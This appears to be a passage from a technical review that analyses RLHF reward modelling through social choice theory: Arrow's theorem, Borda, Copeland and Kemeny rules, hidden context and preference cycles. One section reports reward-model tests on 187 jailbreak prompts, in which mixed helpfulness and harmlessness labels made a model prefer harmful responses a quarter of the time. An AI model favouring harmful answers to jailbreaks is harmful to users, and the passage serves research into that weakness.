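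On single-peaked profiles with an odd number of raters, Copeland's and Kemeny's rules both return the majority order, so they satisfy all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain. Borda's rule still breaks IIA on these profiles. In the earlier example of five raters, three rank X>Y>Z and two rank Y>Z>X, and Borda's rule puts Y first by 7 points to 6. If the two switch to Y>X>Z, X wins by 8 to 7, even though no rater has changed their view of X against Y. Both profiles are single-peaked because no rater ranks Y last.

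Single-peaked preferences are sufficient but not necessary to avoid cycles. Dasgupta and Maskin show that an extension of majority rule satisfies unanimity, IIA and equal treatment on any set of permitted preferences that can't produce a Condorcet cycle.

But a rule's designer can't require raters' rankings to fit a line. If eleven people ranked three options at random, the chance that at least one option was never ranked last would be only about 3.5 percent. Real preferences have more structure, but how much depends on the subject. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) looks for this structure in a benchmark that tests language models on 57 academic subjects, treating the models as the options and measures such as accuracy, speed and answer length as the raters. In 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures, the rankings were single-peaked in every subject. But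 a search through sets of three measures found majority cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects, so a rule for such data still needs a way to handle cycles.

### Protecting neighbors in the ranking

Young and Levenglick proposed a weaker condition, local independence of irrelevant alternatives. Electowiki's *Local independence of irrelevant alternatives* defines it as the requirement that deleting the first-place or last-place option leave the rest in the same order. Applying this repeatedly means that any group of options in consecutive places keeps its order when all the others are deleted.

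Kemeny's rule meets this condition. Rearranging a group of options that occupy consecutive places doesn't affect the order of any pair that includes an option outside the group. The group's order must therefore have the fewest possible disagreements with the raters on pairs within the group, because otherwise rearranging it would improve the whole ranking. So that order is also a Kemeny ranking of the group by itself. Young (1988) proved that Kemeny's rule is the only one that satisfies a variant of IIA of this kind together with several other standard conditions.

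For the eleven raters, Kemeny's ranking is A>B>C. Deleting C leaves A above B, and deleting A leaves B above C. But deleting B puts C above A, because a majority prefers C to A. The condition doesn't cover this deletion because B is in the middle. Borda's rule fails the condition on the same profile, since deleting C, which it ranks last, changes B>A to A>B. Copeland's rule fails too, because the same deletion turns a tie between A and B into a win for A.

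Local independence helps keep weak options from distorting the order of strong ones. Adding any number of poor responses to a list doesn't change the order of the others if the poor ones all finish at the bottom of Kemeny's ranking. But nobody can tell beforehand where a new option will finish.

In 1980 the economist Ariel Rubinstein characterized Copeland's rule using a different condition, which *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* calls independence of irrelevant defeats. In the paper's version for winners, changing the margin between two options other than x and y can't change the winner from x to y. Copeland's and Borda's rules both meet this condition because an option's score depends only on its own comparisons.

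Under Kemeny's rule, the order of two options can depend on how raters compare two others. Suppose that W beats Y by 9 votes, X beats Z by 9, Z beats W by 3, and W and Y each beat X by 1. If Y beats Z by 9, Kemeny's ranking is W>Y>X>Z, which contradicts only Z's win over W. If Z beats Y by 9 instead, the ranking is X>Z>W>Y, which contradicts only the two one-vote wins over X. The winner changes from W to X even though the vote between W and X stays the same.

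### Counting the options in between

Maskin objects to IIA because it prevents a rule from considering how strongly raters prefer one option to another. Ballots don't measure this strength directly, but Maskin argues that they contain some evidence of it. If a rater ranks z between x and y, their preference between x and y is probably stronger than if they rank z above or below both.

The argument starts with an observer who has no reason to expect any option to be better than another. Suppose a rater prefers x to y, and the options x, y and z give high, middle and low satisfaction in some order. If z is in the middle, the gap between x and y runs from high to low. If z is highest or lowest, the gap covers only part of that distance. The gap is therefore larger on average when z is between x and y. For example, if each option's level is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the average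 gap is 1/2 when z is in between and 1/4 when it isn't.

Maskin therefore proposes modified independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the consensus order of x and y may depend only on how each rater orders them and how many options each rater places between them. This still prevents spoilers like the one in the primary example, because Rubio's supporters moved him from first place to last, and he was not between Kasich and Trump in either position. Plurality and runoff voting both fail the condition.

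Borda's rule satisfies the modified condition, because the difference between the points a rater gives to x and y depends only on their order and on the number of options between them. When the four raters switch from B>C>A to B>A>C, C is no longer between B and A, so the condition allows Borda's rule to change the order of A and B. When they switch from B>C>A to C>A>B instead, C is directly above A before and after, so the condition requires the order of A and C to stay the same. Kemeny's and Copeland's rules change that order, so they break the modified condition.

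Maskin's theorem says that Borda's is the only rule that satisfies modified independence together with several other conditions:

- The rule accepts every profile and treats all raters alike and all options alike.
- If raters move x up relative to y, x can't fall relative to y in the consensus, and if some raters change from preferring y to preferring x, a tie between the two becomes a win for x. This is positive responsiveness.
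- If several groups produce the same ranking without ties, the option at the top of it also comes first when the groups are pooled.
- The rule is continuous, which means roughly that the consensus can't jump from x above y to y above x without passing through a tie.

Maskin assumes a population so large that each rater is a negligible part of it, and argues that nearly all standard voting methods meet these other conditions.

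The eleven raters use only the rankings A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B. Maskin uses this case to explain the proof. Suppose first that a third of a large population gives each ranking. If the rule put A above B, equal treatment of options would also require it to put B above C and C above A, because renaming A as B, B as C and C as A only changes which group gives which ranking. The result would be a cycle. Putting B above A would create the reverse cycle, so A and B must tie.

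If some people now switch between A>B>C and C>A>B, which both put A directly above B, modified independence preserves the tie between A and B as long as two thirds of the population prefer A to B. By positive responsiveness, A finishes above B if the share is more than two thirds and below B if it is less. Among the eleven raters the share is 7/11, or 64 percent, so B finishes above A. By the same test, B finishes above C because 82 percent prefer B to C, and A finishes above C because only 55 percent prefer C to A. The result is B>A>C, Borda's ranking.

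The threshold is two thirds because each rater who prefers B to A in these rankings puts B two places higher, while each rater who prefers A to B puts A only one place higher. The four B>C>A raters therefore count double and outweigh the other seven by 8 to 7.

### Objections to singling out Borda

The evidence about strength of preference supports relaxing IIA, but it doesn't support Borda's exact weights. Let t be the average gap in satisfaction between a rater's first and second choices, and s the average gap between second and third. The seven raters who prefer A to B gain 5t + 2s in total if A is ranked above B, and the other four gain 4t + 4s if B is ranked above A. B should be ahead only if t is less than 2s. If raters typically care a lot about their first choice and little about the rest, A should be ahead. Maskin acknowledges that rankings alone can't show whether gaps at the top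 of a list are larger than gaps at the bottom. The calculation also assumes that one rater's satisfaction can be compared with another's, which Arrow deliberately avoided assuming.

The number of options ranked between A and B depends on who compiled the list, as in the dispute over Saari's argument. Suppose someone adds a near-copy of A, which every rater places directly below A. The Borda scores become 23 for A, 17 for B, 14 for C and 12 for the copy, so A overtakes B. The copy gives no information about how strongly anyone prefers A to B. It also violates the assumption of Maskin's observer that no option differs systematically from the others, because it is more like A than like B. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies are especially common among responses generated by a language model.

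*The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, defends Maskin's conclusion by saying that Borda's rule uses more information than other systems, including those that use only pairwise votes. Borda's rule does use more information than plurality voting, but not more than Kemeny's rule, since Borda's and Kemeny's rules both need only the table of pairwise counts.

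Maskin's theorem also depends on its other conditions when there are only three options. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs three-option rules that satisfy modified independence and other sensible conditions but are far from Borda's. The exceptions seem to be limited to three options. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) extends Maskin's result to finite numbers of voters and more than three options. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, also cover finite groups, by also requiring that a small change in voters' preferences not affect the result too much.

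A more basic difficulty is that other ways of weakening IIA lead to other rules. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) proposes a version called coherent IIA and proves that, with five widely accepted conditions, it singles out a method based on majority comparisons. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) extends the conditions that single out majority rule for two options, but does so differently from Maskin and arrives at a rule that chooses the option whose worst defeat is narrowest. For the eleven raters, that option is A.

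The weaker conditions divide the three rules as follows:

| Condition | Borda | Copeland | Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIA on all profiles | No | No | No |
| IIA on single-peaked profiles with an odd number of raters | No | Yes | Yes |
| Local independence | No | No | Yes |
| Independence of irrelevant defeats | Yes | Yes | No |
| Modified independence | Yes | No | No |

Choosing a rule by its independence condition therefore means deciding which influences are legitimate.

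### What the theorem doesn't show

Arrow's theorem proves only that every rule fails at least one condition on at least one profile or pair of profiles. It doesn't establish how often this happens or how much harm it does.

Pandit and Cutrone (2023), in *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems*, used simulations to estimate how often each rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. For each pair of options in a random profile, they redrew the ballots 500 times, keeping the number of voters who preferred each option in the pair the same. If any redraw changed the pair's order in the rule's result, they counted a violation for that profile. With three options, 10,000 voters and every division of the voters among the rankings equally likely, they found violations in 84 percent of profiles for Borda's rule and almost 100 percent for Copeland's. The figure was 76 percent for ranked pairs,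 which gives the same rankings as Kemeny's rule when there are three options and no ties. With four options, all three figures were above 98 percent.

These figures are high partly because the test is strict. It checks whether any of 500 wholesale changes of opinion about the other options could affect a pair's ranking, and real opinions rarely change that much at once. Pairwise majority voting, which can't break IIA, failed to give a transitive ranking in only 6 percent of the profiles with three options, but in 67 percent with six. All these results assume random preferences, which Sana and colleagues describe as a highly unrealistic model of elections.

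Sana and colleagues instead measured the size of the disturbance in real elections, by removing each candidate in turn and checking how much the order of the others changed. A score of 1 means the order never changed, and 0 means it was completely reversed every time. Across 1,070 Scottish local elections, Borda's rule most often scored highest of the five rules they tested. In one five-candidate ward in Renfrewshire, it scored 0.93. Removing each candidate in turn leaves 30 pairs to check, and only 2 changed order under Borda's rule, compared with 6 under plurality voting and 8 under the single transferable vote, which Scotland uses.

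The study didn't test Copeland's or Kemeny's rule. In the Renfrewshire ward, both would have scored 1 unless there was an exact draw between two candidates, because the majorities there contained no cycle. Without a cycle, deleting a candidate doesn't change the majority order of the rest.

Arrow's theorem still leaves some rules better than others. Plurality voting and Kemeny's rule both break IIA, but of the two, only plurality can elect a candidate who loses every pairwise comparison. A group's choice can also still be meaningful. When the pairwise majorities contain no cycle, they give one ranking that doesn't depend on irrelevant options. The eleven raters' majorities do form a cycle, but nine of the raters prefer B to C, and both Borda's and Kemeny's rules rank B above C.

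The theorem covers only rules that take rankings as input and return one ranking. It doesn't apply directly to rules that use measured strengths of preference or that choose an option at random with suitable probabilities. Hervé Moulin writes in a foreword to the handbook by Brandt and colleagues that Arrow's work had an "immensely positive influence" despite its discouraging result, because it opened the way to judging democratic institutions by explicit principles.

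## What does fitting one reward to pooled comparisons compute?

Sorting responses by their rewards produces a ranking, so fitting a reward to many people's comparisons is an aggregation rule. If the model can give each response any reward, and raters compare every pair equally often, the rule is Borda's. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) notes that fitting a reward applies an aggregation rule even when designers intend to stay neutral about how to aggregate preferences.

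### From the loss to Borda's ranking

Take one prompt with a fixed list of responses, and let P(x,y) be the share of raters who prefer x to y. With unlimited comparisons, a Bradley–Terry fit chooses the rewards r that minimize the loss

L(r) = − the sum of P(x,y) × log σ(r(x) − r(y)) over all ordered pairs x, y

Here σ(t) is 1/(1 + e^(−t)), so σ(r(x) − r(y)) is the Bradley–Terry model's prediction for P(x,y). The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to a preference that many raters have.

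1. Raising r(x) slightly changes the loss at a rate equal to the sum, over the other responses y, of σ(r(x) − r(y)) − P(x,y). Each pair contributes the predicted share minus the actual share.
2. At the minimum this rate is zero for every response. The sum of P(x,y) over the other responses therefore equals the sum of σ(r(x) − r(y)). The first of these sums is x's Borda score divided by the number of raters.
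3. Now add 1/2 to both sums, as if x had also drawn with itself. The second sum becomes f(r(x)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z, including x. This function is the same for every response and always rises with t, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

The loss sometimes has no minimum. For example, if every rater prefers one response to all the others, the loss keeps falling as that response's reward rises. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, add a small penalty on squared rewards, which guarantees a single minimum. The penalty adds a positive multiple of r(x) to the rate in step 1. This term also rises with r(x), so the rewards still rank the responses in Borda order.

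Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 2 back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who studied chess tournaments in the 1920s. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, as did Ford. They all assumed that the Bradley–Terry model generates the comparisons. If it does, the fit recovers the true rewards, and the Borda, Copeland and Kemeny rules all give the same order. Anderson and colleagues came closest to the general theorem in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for RLHF.

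*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that the theorem covers only unrestricted rewards. A real reward model scores all responses with one shared set of parameters, so its ranking can differ from Borda's.

### The eleven raters' rewards

If the eleven raters compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted rewards are about 0.12 for A, 0.25 for B and −0.37 for C. (Only the differences matter, so the rewards can be shifted to add up to zero.) The order is B>A>C, as the Borda scores of 13, 12 and 8 require. But the model's predictions are poor:

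| Preference | Actual share of raters | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 64% | 47% |
| B over C | 82% | 65% |
| C over A | 55% | 38% |

The model gets two of the three majorities wrong, and each prediction is about 17 percentage points too low. The errors are equal because step 2 makes each option's errors cancel. If the model underrates A against B, it must overrate A against C by the same amount, and the same holds for B and C. More raters with the same mix of opinions would not reduce the errors.

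In his argument for Borda's rule, Saari removes the cyclic part of the majority margins, which is 11/3 per pair for these raters. Removing it lowers each share in the table by 16.7 points, almost exactly the model's error. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore discards the cycle as noise, whether or not the raters who produced it were mistaken.

No other choice of rewards would remove the errors. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, explain this using log-odds. In the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers x to y equals r(x) − r(y), so the log-odds must add up to zero around a loop such as A over B, B over C and C over A. For the eleven raters, these log-odds are 0.56, 1.50 and 0.18, which add up to about 2.2, so no set of rewards can match all three.

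### Majority labels give Copeland's ranking

Some developers collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems have used this method, which treats the minority's votes as noise.

Each share P(x,y) then becomes 1 if the majority prefers x and 0 if it prefers y. The proof still works, because it needs only that the two shares for each pair add up to 1. But the sum of x's shares is now the number of pairwise comparisons that x wins, so the fitted rewards follow Copeland's ranking. With the eleven raters, each option wins one comparison, so all three rewards are equal and the model predicts a 50–50 split on every pair, including the one that B won by 9 to 2.

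With only a few raters per pair, the result falls between Borda's rule and Copeland's. In the earlier example, Borda's rule puts Y ahead of the Condorcet winner X. Suppose now that the population is large, with 60 percent ranking the responses X>Y>Z and 40 percent ranking them Y>Z>X, and that a developer draws new raters for each of many nearly identical prompts, so the model learns from the average label. With one rater per pair, Y averages 1.40 wins and X averages 1.20. If the developer takes the majority of three raters, X wins each of its comparisons 65 percent of the time, but Y still leads by 1.35 to 1.30. With five raters, X's chance rises to 68 percent, and X leads by 1.37 to 1.32. The number of raters per comparison can therefore change which response the model learns to favor.

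### One rater for each comparison

Borda's rule can rank a Condorcet winner below another option. But Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that reward modeling ranks a Condorcet winner first if exactly one rater labels each pair of responses, even if different raters label different pairs. They argue that collecting one label per pair is normal practice, because a second would double the cost, and they offer the theorem as an explanation of why RLHF works well.

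The two results are consistent. With one label per pair, every recorded share is 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score equals its number of majority wins. Xiao and colleagues derive the Borda and Copeland results from the same equation. Their theorem guarantees that the rewards respect the majority in the recorded labels, which for each pair is only one person's choice.

The fitted rewards may not match the majority preferences of the population from which the raters came. In the example with X, Y and Z, suppose a developer draws one rater at random for each of the three pairs. X, the population's Condorcet winner, wins both of its comparisons only 36 percent of the time. Y wins both of its own 40 percent of the time, and the labels form a cycle in the remaining 24 percent. If the model then learns from many similar prompts that it can't tell apart, the labels average out to the population's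 shares, and the rewards again follow Borda's order.

The theorem is therefore weak evidence about why RLHF works. Xiao and colleagues call the consistency "largely incidental" and warn that it can disappear if developers collect several labels per pair. In that case they recommend fitting to each pair's majority label, though they acknowledge this requires many more raters and much more data.

The result also requires the small penalty on rewards. A Condorcet winner in the labels has won every recorded comparison, so without the penalty, raising its reward would always lower the loss.

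Even with one label per pair, the fit can violate unanimity. If the three labels are X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, each preference is unanimous among the recorded labels for that pair, but the fit gives all three responses the same reward.

InstructGPT's contractors instead each ranked a whole set of responses. If one person supplies all the comparisons for a prompt, the labels can't form a cycle, and unrestricted rewards for that prompt reproduce the person's ranking. A randomly chosen rater would then put X first 60 percent of the time. This amounts to choosing a dictator at random for each prompt, until the model starts to generalize across prompts.

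### Which responses the raters compare

A Borda score depends on the list of options, and in RLHF that list is a sample. Halpern and colleagues therefore define a response's Borda score as the probability that a random rater prefers it to a randomly drawn comparison response. If a developer draws the comparison responses from a different source, the same raters can produce a different ranking.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the same 3–2 split as the X, Y and Z example, but calls the options blue, red and green. A reward fitted only to blue and red favors blue. Adding green makes the fitted reward favor red, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue.

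The fitted rewards also depend on how often each response is sampled. Among the eleven raters, B finishes ahead of A only because it does much better against C. If the developer samples A and B equally often, A overtakes B once C appears less than three quarters as often as either. If C never appears, A's reward exceeds B's by 0.56, the log-odds of a 7–4 split. A developer who filters out weak responses before collecting comparisons can therefore reverse the order of the strong ones.

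If some pairs come up more often than we'd expect from how often each response appears, the rewards may not follow any Borda score. Step 3 of the proof uses the same function f for every response, which requires every response to face the same mix of opponents.

The source of the comparisons also affects how useful the trained model is. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a theoretical paper from 2026, studies how far RLHF falls short of the best possible average usefulness when users have different preferences. It finds that RLHF can come close to the best if the compared responses are distributed like the model's outputs before RLHF. When the two distributions differ, some loss is unavoidable, but it is moderate unless they differ greatly. So Borda's dependence on the sample doesn't necessarily make the trained model much worse for the average user, though it can change which response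 ranks first.

### Near-duplicate responses

Adding a near-copy of one option can change the Borda ranking, so it can also change the order of the fitted rewards. Suppose the eleven raters also compare A′, a paraphrase of A. They judge A′ against B and C just as they judge A, and they split evenly between A and A′. If they compare all pairs equally often, A's reward goes from 0.12 below B's to about 0.05 above it.

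Adding a copy of a response helps the original against responses it beats and hurts it against responses that beat it. A draws with its copy A′, which counts as half a win in A's average score, while B wins only 36 percent of its comparisons with A′, so A gains on B. By the same calculation, a paraphrase of C would help C against A but hurt it against B.

Paraphrases are harder to find and merge than exact copies. Halpern and colleagues describe a formal condition by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang for handling them. If a new response is close enough to an existing one, the two must get nearly the same reward, and every earlier response's reward must barely change. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang prove that the standard Bradley–Terry fit does not meet this condition. In the example, A and A′ get the same reward, but adding A′ changes the sign of the gap between A and B, however similar the wordings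 of A and A′ are.

The proposed repair gives each response a weight. It places the responses in a space where similar ones lie close together, draws random points from that space, and assigns each point to the nearest response. A response's weight is the share of points assigned to it, and the fit weights each comparison by the product of its two responses' weights. Near-copies divide a region between them, so adding one doesn't increase the region's total weight. If A and A′ each get half of A's former weight and B and C keep theirs, the fit gives A, B and C exactly their original rewards.

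The guarantee holds if raters' preferences change smoothly across the space. That is reasonable for paraphrases, but less so for two medical answers that differ only in the dose. The developer no longer has to identify duplicates, but does have to choose how to measure similarity, and the weights depend on that choice. A response may get a large weight because it has no close neighbors, even if the language model almost never produces anything like it.

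### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's judgment but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity, the instructions they followed or a passing mood. The Borda theorem applies to all of these, because the fit depends only on the share of comparisons each response wins.

Their main example is a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. A reward fitted to everyone's comparisons therefore discourages the chatbot from mentioning the grant. This slightly improves the answers for most users, but it can leave low-income students without information they need to afford college.

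Giving the majority less influence would not always bring the rewards closer to what benefits people most on average. Suppose that 60 percent of raters value responses X, Y and Z at 10, 3 and 2. Another 30 percent value them at 0, 3 and 2, and the remaining 10 percent at 0, 1 and 2. X has the highest average value, at 6, followed by Y at 2.8 and Z at 2. Majorities also prefer X to Y, X to Z and Y to Z. But Borda's rule puts Y first, because Y beats Z 90 percent of the time while X beats Z only 60 percent of the time. The fitted reward therefore ranks Y above X, even though X has the higher average value and most raters prefer it.

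Siththaranjan and colleagues explain the gap by showing that a response's Borda score is its average percentile across contexts. Its percentile in each context is its position when all the responses are ranked by their value in that context. A percentile can't go above 100, however much a response matters to someone, so very strong preferences lose influence. That hurts the students who need the grant, but it also limits the influence of people with extreme demands.

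The two orders agree if the context only adds random noise, independently and with the same distribution for every response. But in general, no method can recover average values from comparisons alone. Suppose half the raters value Y 3 points more than X, and the other half value it 1 point less. Y then has the higher average value. If the first half instead valued Y 1 point more and the second half 3 points less, X would have the higher average value, but the comparisons would still split evenly.

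Raters who know how the fit works can also gain by misreporting. The two C>A>B raters among the eleven prefer A to B, but B has the highest reward. If they report A>C>B instead, the Borda scores become 14 for A, 13 for B and 6 for C, and A gets the highest reward.

### Experiments with hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data. Each option was a number a between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were always worth a, while the others were worth either 2a or nothing, with equal probability, so every option's average value was a. But an option just below 0.8 wins about 90 percent of its comparisons, while one just above wins only 45 percent. The learned rewards closely matched the Borda scores and differed from the average values.

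They then used a dataset released by Anthropic, in which raters had judged some pairs of chatbot responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The prompts in the two parts differed so much that a reward model could infer from them which standard applied. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the other standard. They fine-tuned the language model LLAMA-2-7B into reward models, using the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels or both.

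The researchers tested these models on 187 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt came with one safe response and one harmful one. They also measured how often each model agreed with people about which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
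| Helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both sets of labels was nearly as good at judging helpfulness as the one trained on helpfulness alone, but it preferred the harmful response for a quarter of the jailbreak prompts. This is good evidence that mixing two standards in one reward can weaken a safety standard. It is weaker evidence about Borda's rule, since almost any compromise between the standards would put that rate between 3.7 and 52.4 percent. The test covered only the reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

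Distributional preference learning, the researchers' method, predicts a range of scores for each response instead of one number. A wide range suggests that hidden context affects the judgments. In one version of the method, the features of the responses explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77 percent for the harmlessness labels, but only 53 percent for the two combined. The method could therefore detect the conflict without knowing which standard each label followed.

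It could also make the reward more cautious. The researchers scored each response at the 1st percentile of its predicted range, which penalizes responses that are good by one standard and bad by the other. In the version that worked best, the model scored the harmful response higher on 13.4 percent of the jailbreak prompts, about half the standard model's rate. It agreed with people on helpfulness 66.2 percent of the time, two percentage points less than the standard model.

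These experiments date from 2023 and used a model that is small by current standards. Later work has tested related predictions. In controlled experiments, Maura-Rivero and colleagues found that standard RLHF was worse than their alternative at following majority preferences, handling cycles and ignoring irrelevant options. Dong and colleagues measured the error that remains because one reward can't fit cyclic preferences, using real preference datasets that included joke ratings and sushi rankings. This error grew as their reward models made finer distinctions between responses, because those distinctions exposed more disagreement.

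### How training magnifies small differences

A reward model's scores affect users only through the language model trained on them. Halpern and colleagues give the formula for the best possible result of that training, when a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point:

new probability of y is proportional to (old probability of y) × e^(β × r(y))

The number β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose that the language model starts out giving A, B and C with equal probability. With the rewards fitted to the eleven raters, training changes the probabilities as follows:

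| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 36% | 41% | 22% |
| 10 | 22% | 78% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 99.8% | Almost 0% |

The reward model scores B 0.12 higher than A, which means it predicts that only 53 percent of raters prefer B. With a weak penalty, the language model still gives B almost every time, even though seven of the eleven raters prefer A.

The result also depends on the language model's starting probabilities. Training multiplies the probability of the response with the highest Borda score by the largest factor, but that response doesn't necessarily become the most common. If the model starts with probabilities of 60 percent for A, 10 percent for B and 30 percent for C, training with a β of 10 nearly quadruples the probability of B, the Borda winner, to 37 percent, but A is still the most common at 63 percent.

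Random errors grow in the same way. When equal numbers of raters give the rankings A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B, the three rewards should be equal. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that chance variation in training would probably leave one slightly higher than the others, and the language model would favor that response for no good reason. If the error is only 0.05 and β is 50, a model that started with equal probabilities would give that response 86 percent of the time. A stronger penalty limits the damage, but only by keeping the model closer to its behavior before it learned from the raters.

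## Does Arrow's theorem apply to learning one reward from many people?

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, argues that Arrow's theorem does apply. Mishra assumes that each rater has a complete, transitive ranking of a model's possible outputs, and that a developer needs a rule to combine these rankings into one. A learned reward produces such a ranking because it gives each output a number, and numbers can't form a cycle. If the training method has to work for any group of raters, and there are at least three outputs, it must break one of Arrow's other conditions. It must sometimes go against a unanimous preference, sometimes let irrelevant options change the order of two others, or always let the same rater decide.

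Changing the loss function doesn't get around this argument, because the theorem covers every rule that combines rankings into a single ranking. It is still an open question whether RLHF fits the theorem's assumptions, and whether developers should care if their method violates its conditions.

Mishra concludes that there is no unique voting rule for training AI democratically, and recommends that developers publish the rule they use. Arrow's theorem leaves many rules that each fail a different condition, so it is not really about uniqueness. But the recommendation makes sense even without the theorem, because a developer who fits a standard reward to pooled comparisons is already using something close to Borda's rule, whether or not anyone chose it.

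### An argument from individual rights

Mishra also claims that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible". This claim rests on a different theorem, by the economist Amartya Sen, who proved that no rule can always respect unanimous preferences and also give each of two people the final say over at least one pair of options.

Suppose rater 1 ranks three outputs R>P>Q and has the final say between R and P. Rater 2 ranks them P>Q>R and has the final say between Q and R. Rater 1 chooses R over P, which rules out P, and rater 2 chooses Q over R, which rules out R. Both raters prefer P to Q, so unanimity rules out Q, and no output is left.

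In Mishra's own example, two raters disagree about whether a chatbot should call a political party fascist, say it isn't, or stay neutral. One ranks the options neutral, fascist, not fascist, and the other not fascist, neutral, fascist. These rankings don't produce Sen's conflict, because choosing "not fascist" would respect unanimity and both of the rights Mishra describes.

Sen's conflict arises when people care about each other's private affairs. If users cared only about the answers they received themselves, a model that adapted to each user could respect everyone's rights and every unanimous preference. Mishra's statement that any model trained with RLHF will be "misaligned with every user in some dimension" is therefore much stronger than the theorem, which shows only that conflict is unavoidable for some sets of preferences.

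### How RLHF differs from an election

In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) list four differences between social choice and RLHF. RLHF has no fixed list of candidates, each rater compares only a few pairs, and the reward model has to score responses that nobody has judged. Finally, social choice theorists evaluate a rule on the ballots cast, while machine learning researchers evaluate a reward model on how well it handles new cases.

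The first two differences don't exempt RLHF from Arrow's theorem. The theorem covers any case with three or more options, so having many options doesn't avoid it. Missing comparisons don't avoid it either, because a rule that can't meet the conditions with complete rankings can't meet them with less information.

The need to score new responses matters more for independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which requires the order of x and y to depend only on how raters order those two. If nobody has compared x and y, a reward model has to rely on judgments of other responses. Those judgments can be evidence of what raters prefer, since raters who disliked one rambling answer will probably dislike another. Because IIA concerns raters' preferences, using this evidence doesn't necessarily violate it. A reward model violates IIA if it reverses the order of x and y when no rater's preference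 between them has changed, as Borda's rule does when four of the eleven raters move C.

Dai and Fleisig treat each prompt together with its response as one option, which would make all of RLHF a single election. But raters compare responses only to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt would not change how well the reward model fits the comparisons, or how the language model trained on it behaves. So it is more natural to apply Arrow's theorem to each prompt separately.

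The remaining conditions are easier to check. Pooled comparisons usually don't record who made them, so no rater can be a dictator. An unrestricted reward respects unanimity because it follows the Borda scores, and it always gives a transitive ranking. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a similar theorem covers rules that return only a winner or a set of acceptable options, so a similar limit applies even if users need only a good response and not a full ranking.

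RLHF might not share Arrow's two remaining assumptions, which are that raters could have any combination of rankings and that rankings are the only information available.

### Do pooled preferences form cycles?

If majority preferences never formed Condorcet cycles, ranking responses by majority would satisfy all of Arrow's other conditions. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair is tied, some reward agrees with the majority on every pair exactly when there is no such cycle.

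They then prove that cycles are almost certain when there are many responses. With n responses and at least three raters, the probability of a cycle is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The first version of the theorem assumes that each rater independently picks one of the n! possible rankings at random. The second uses the Luce model, in which every response has a positive weight. A rater fills the places from the top down, choosing each time among the remaining responses with probability proportional to their weights. All the weights must lie between two fixed positive bounds.

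The exponential comes from multiplying probabilities across independent groups of responses. Three raters with random rankings can rank three responses in 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle, which is 1 in 18. If n responses are divided into separate groups of three, the groups are independent, so the chance that none of them contains a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3). A cycle is therefore at least 43 percent likely with 30 responses and more than 99 percent likely with 300. The same reasoning works for the Luce model, because the bounds on the weights keep the chance of a cycle in each group above a fixed minimum.

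The assumptions limit what we can conclude from this about people. In the Luce model, a random rater prefers x to y with probability w(x)/(w(x) + w(y)), where w(x) is the weight of x. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the logarithm of the weight as the reward. A single reward therefore describes the population perfectly, and the population's majorities contain no cycle. The cycles in the theorem arise because a small panel of raters misrepresents the population.

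Suppose three responses have weights 4, 2 and 1. A panel of three raters produces a cycle about 2.5 percent of the time, and a panel of 101 does so less than 0.1 percent of the time. If all the weights are equal, a larger panel doesn't remove the cycles, but then the population is evenly split on every pair and no order is better than another. The theorem is a good reason not to trust the majorities of a few raters over many similar responses, but it is much weaker evidence that large populations have cyclic preferences.

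The theorem also counts cycles anywhere on the list, including those among bad responses, which would hardly affect a trained model. Liu and colleagues' second result concerns the top of the list. Under the same assumptions, the probability that a panel has a Condorcet winner approaches zero as responses are added. For three raters, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The bounds on the weights matter here too, because they prevent the best response from standing out as the number of responses grows.

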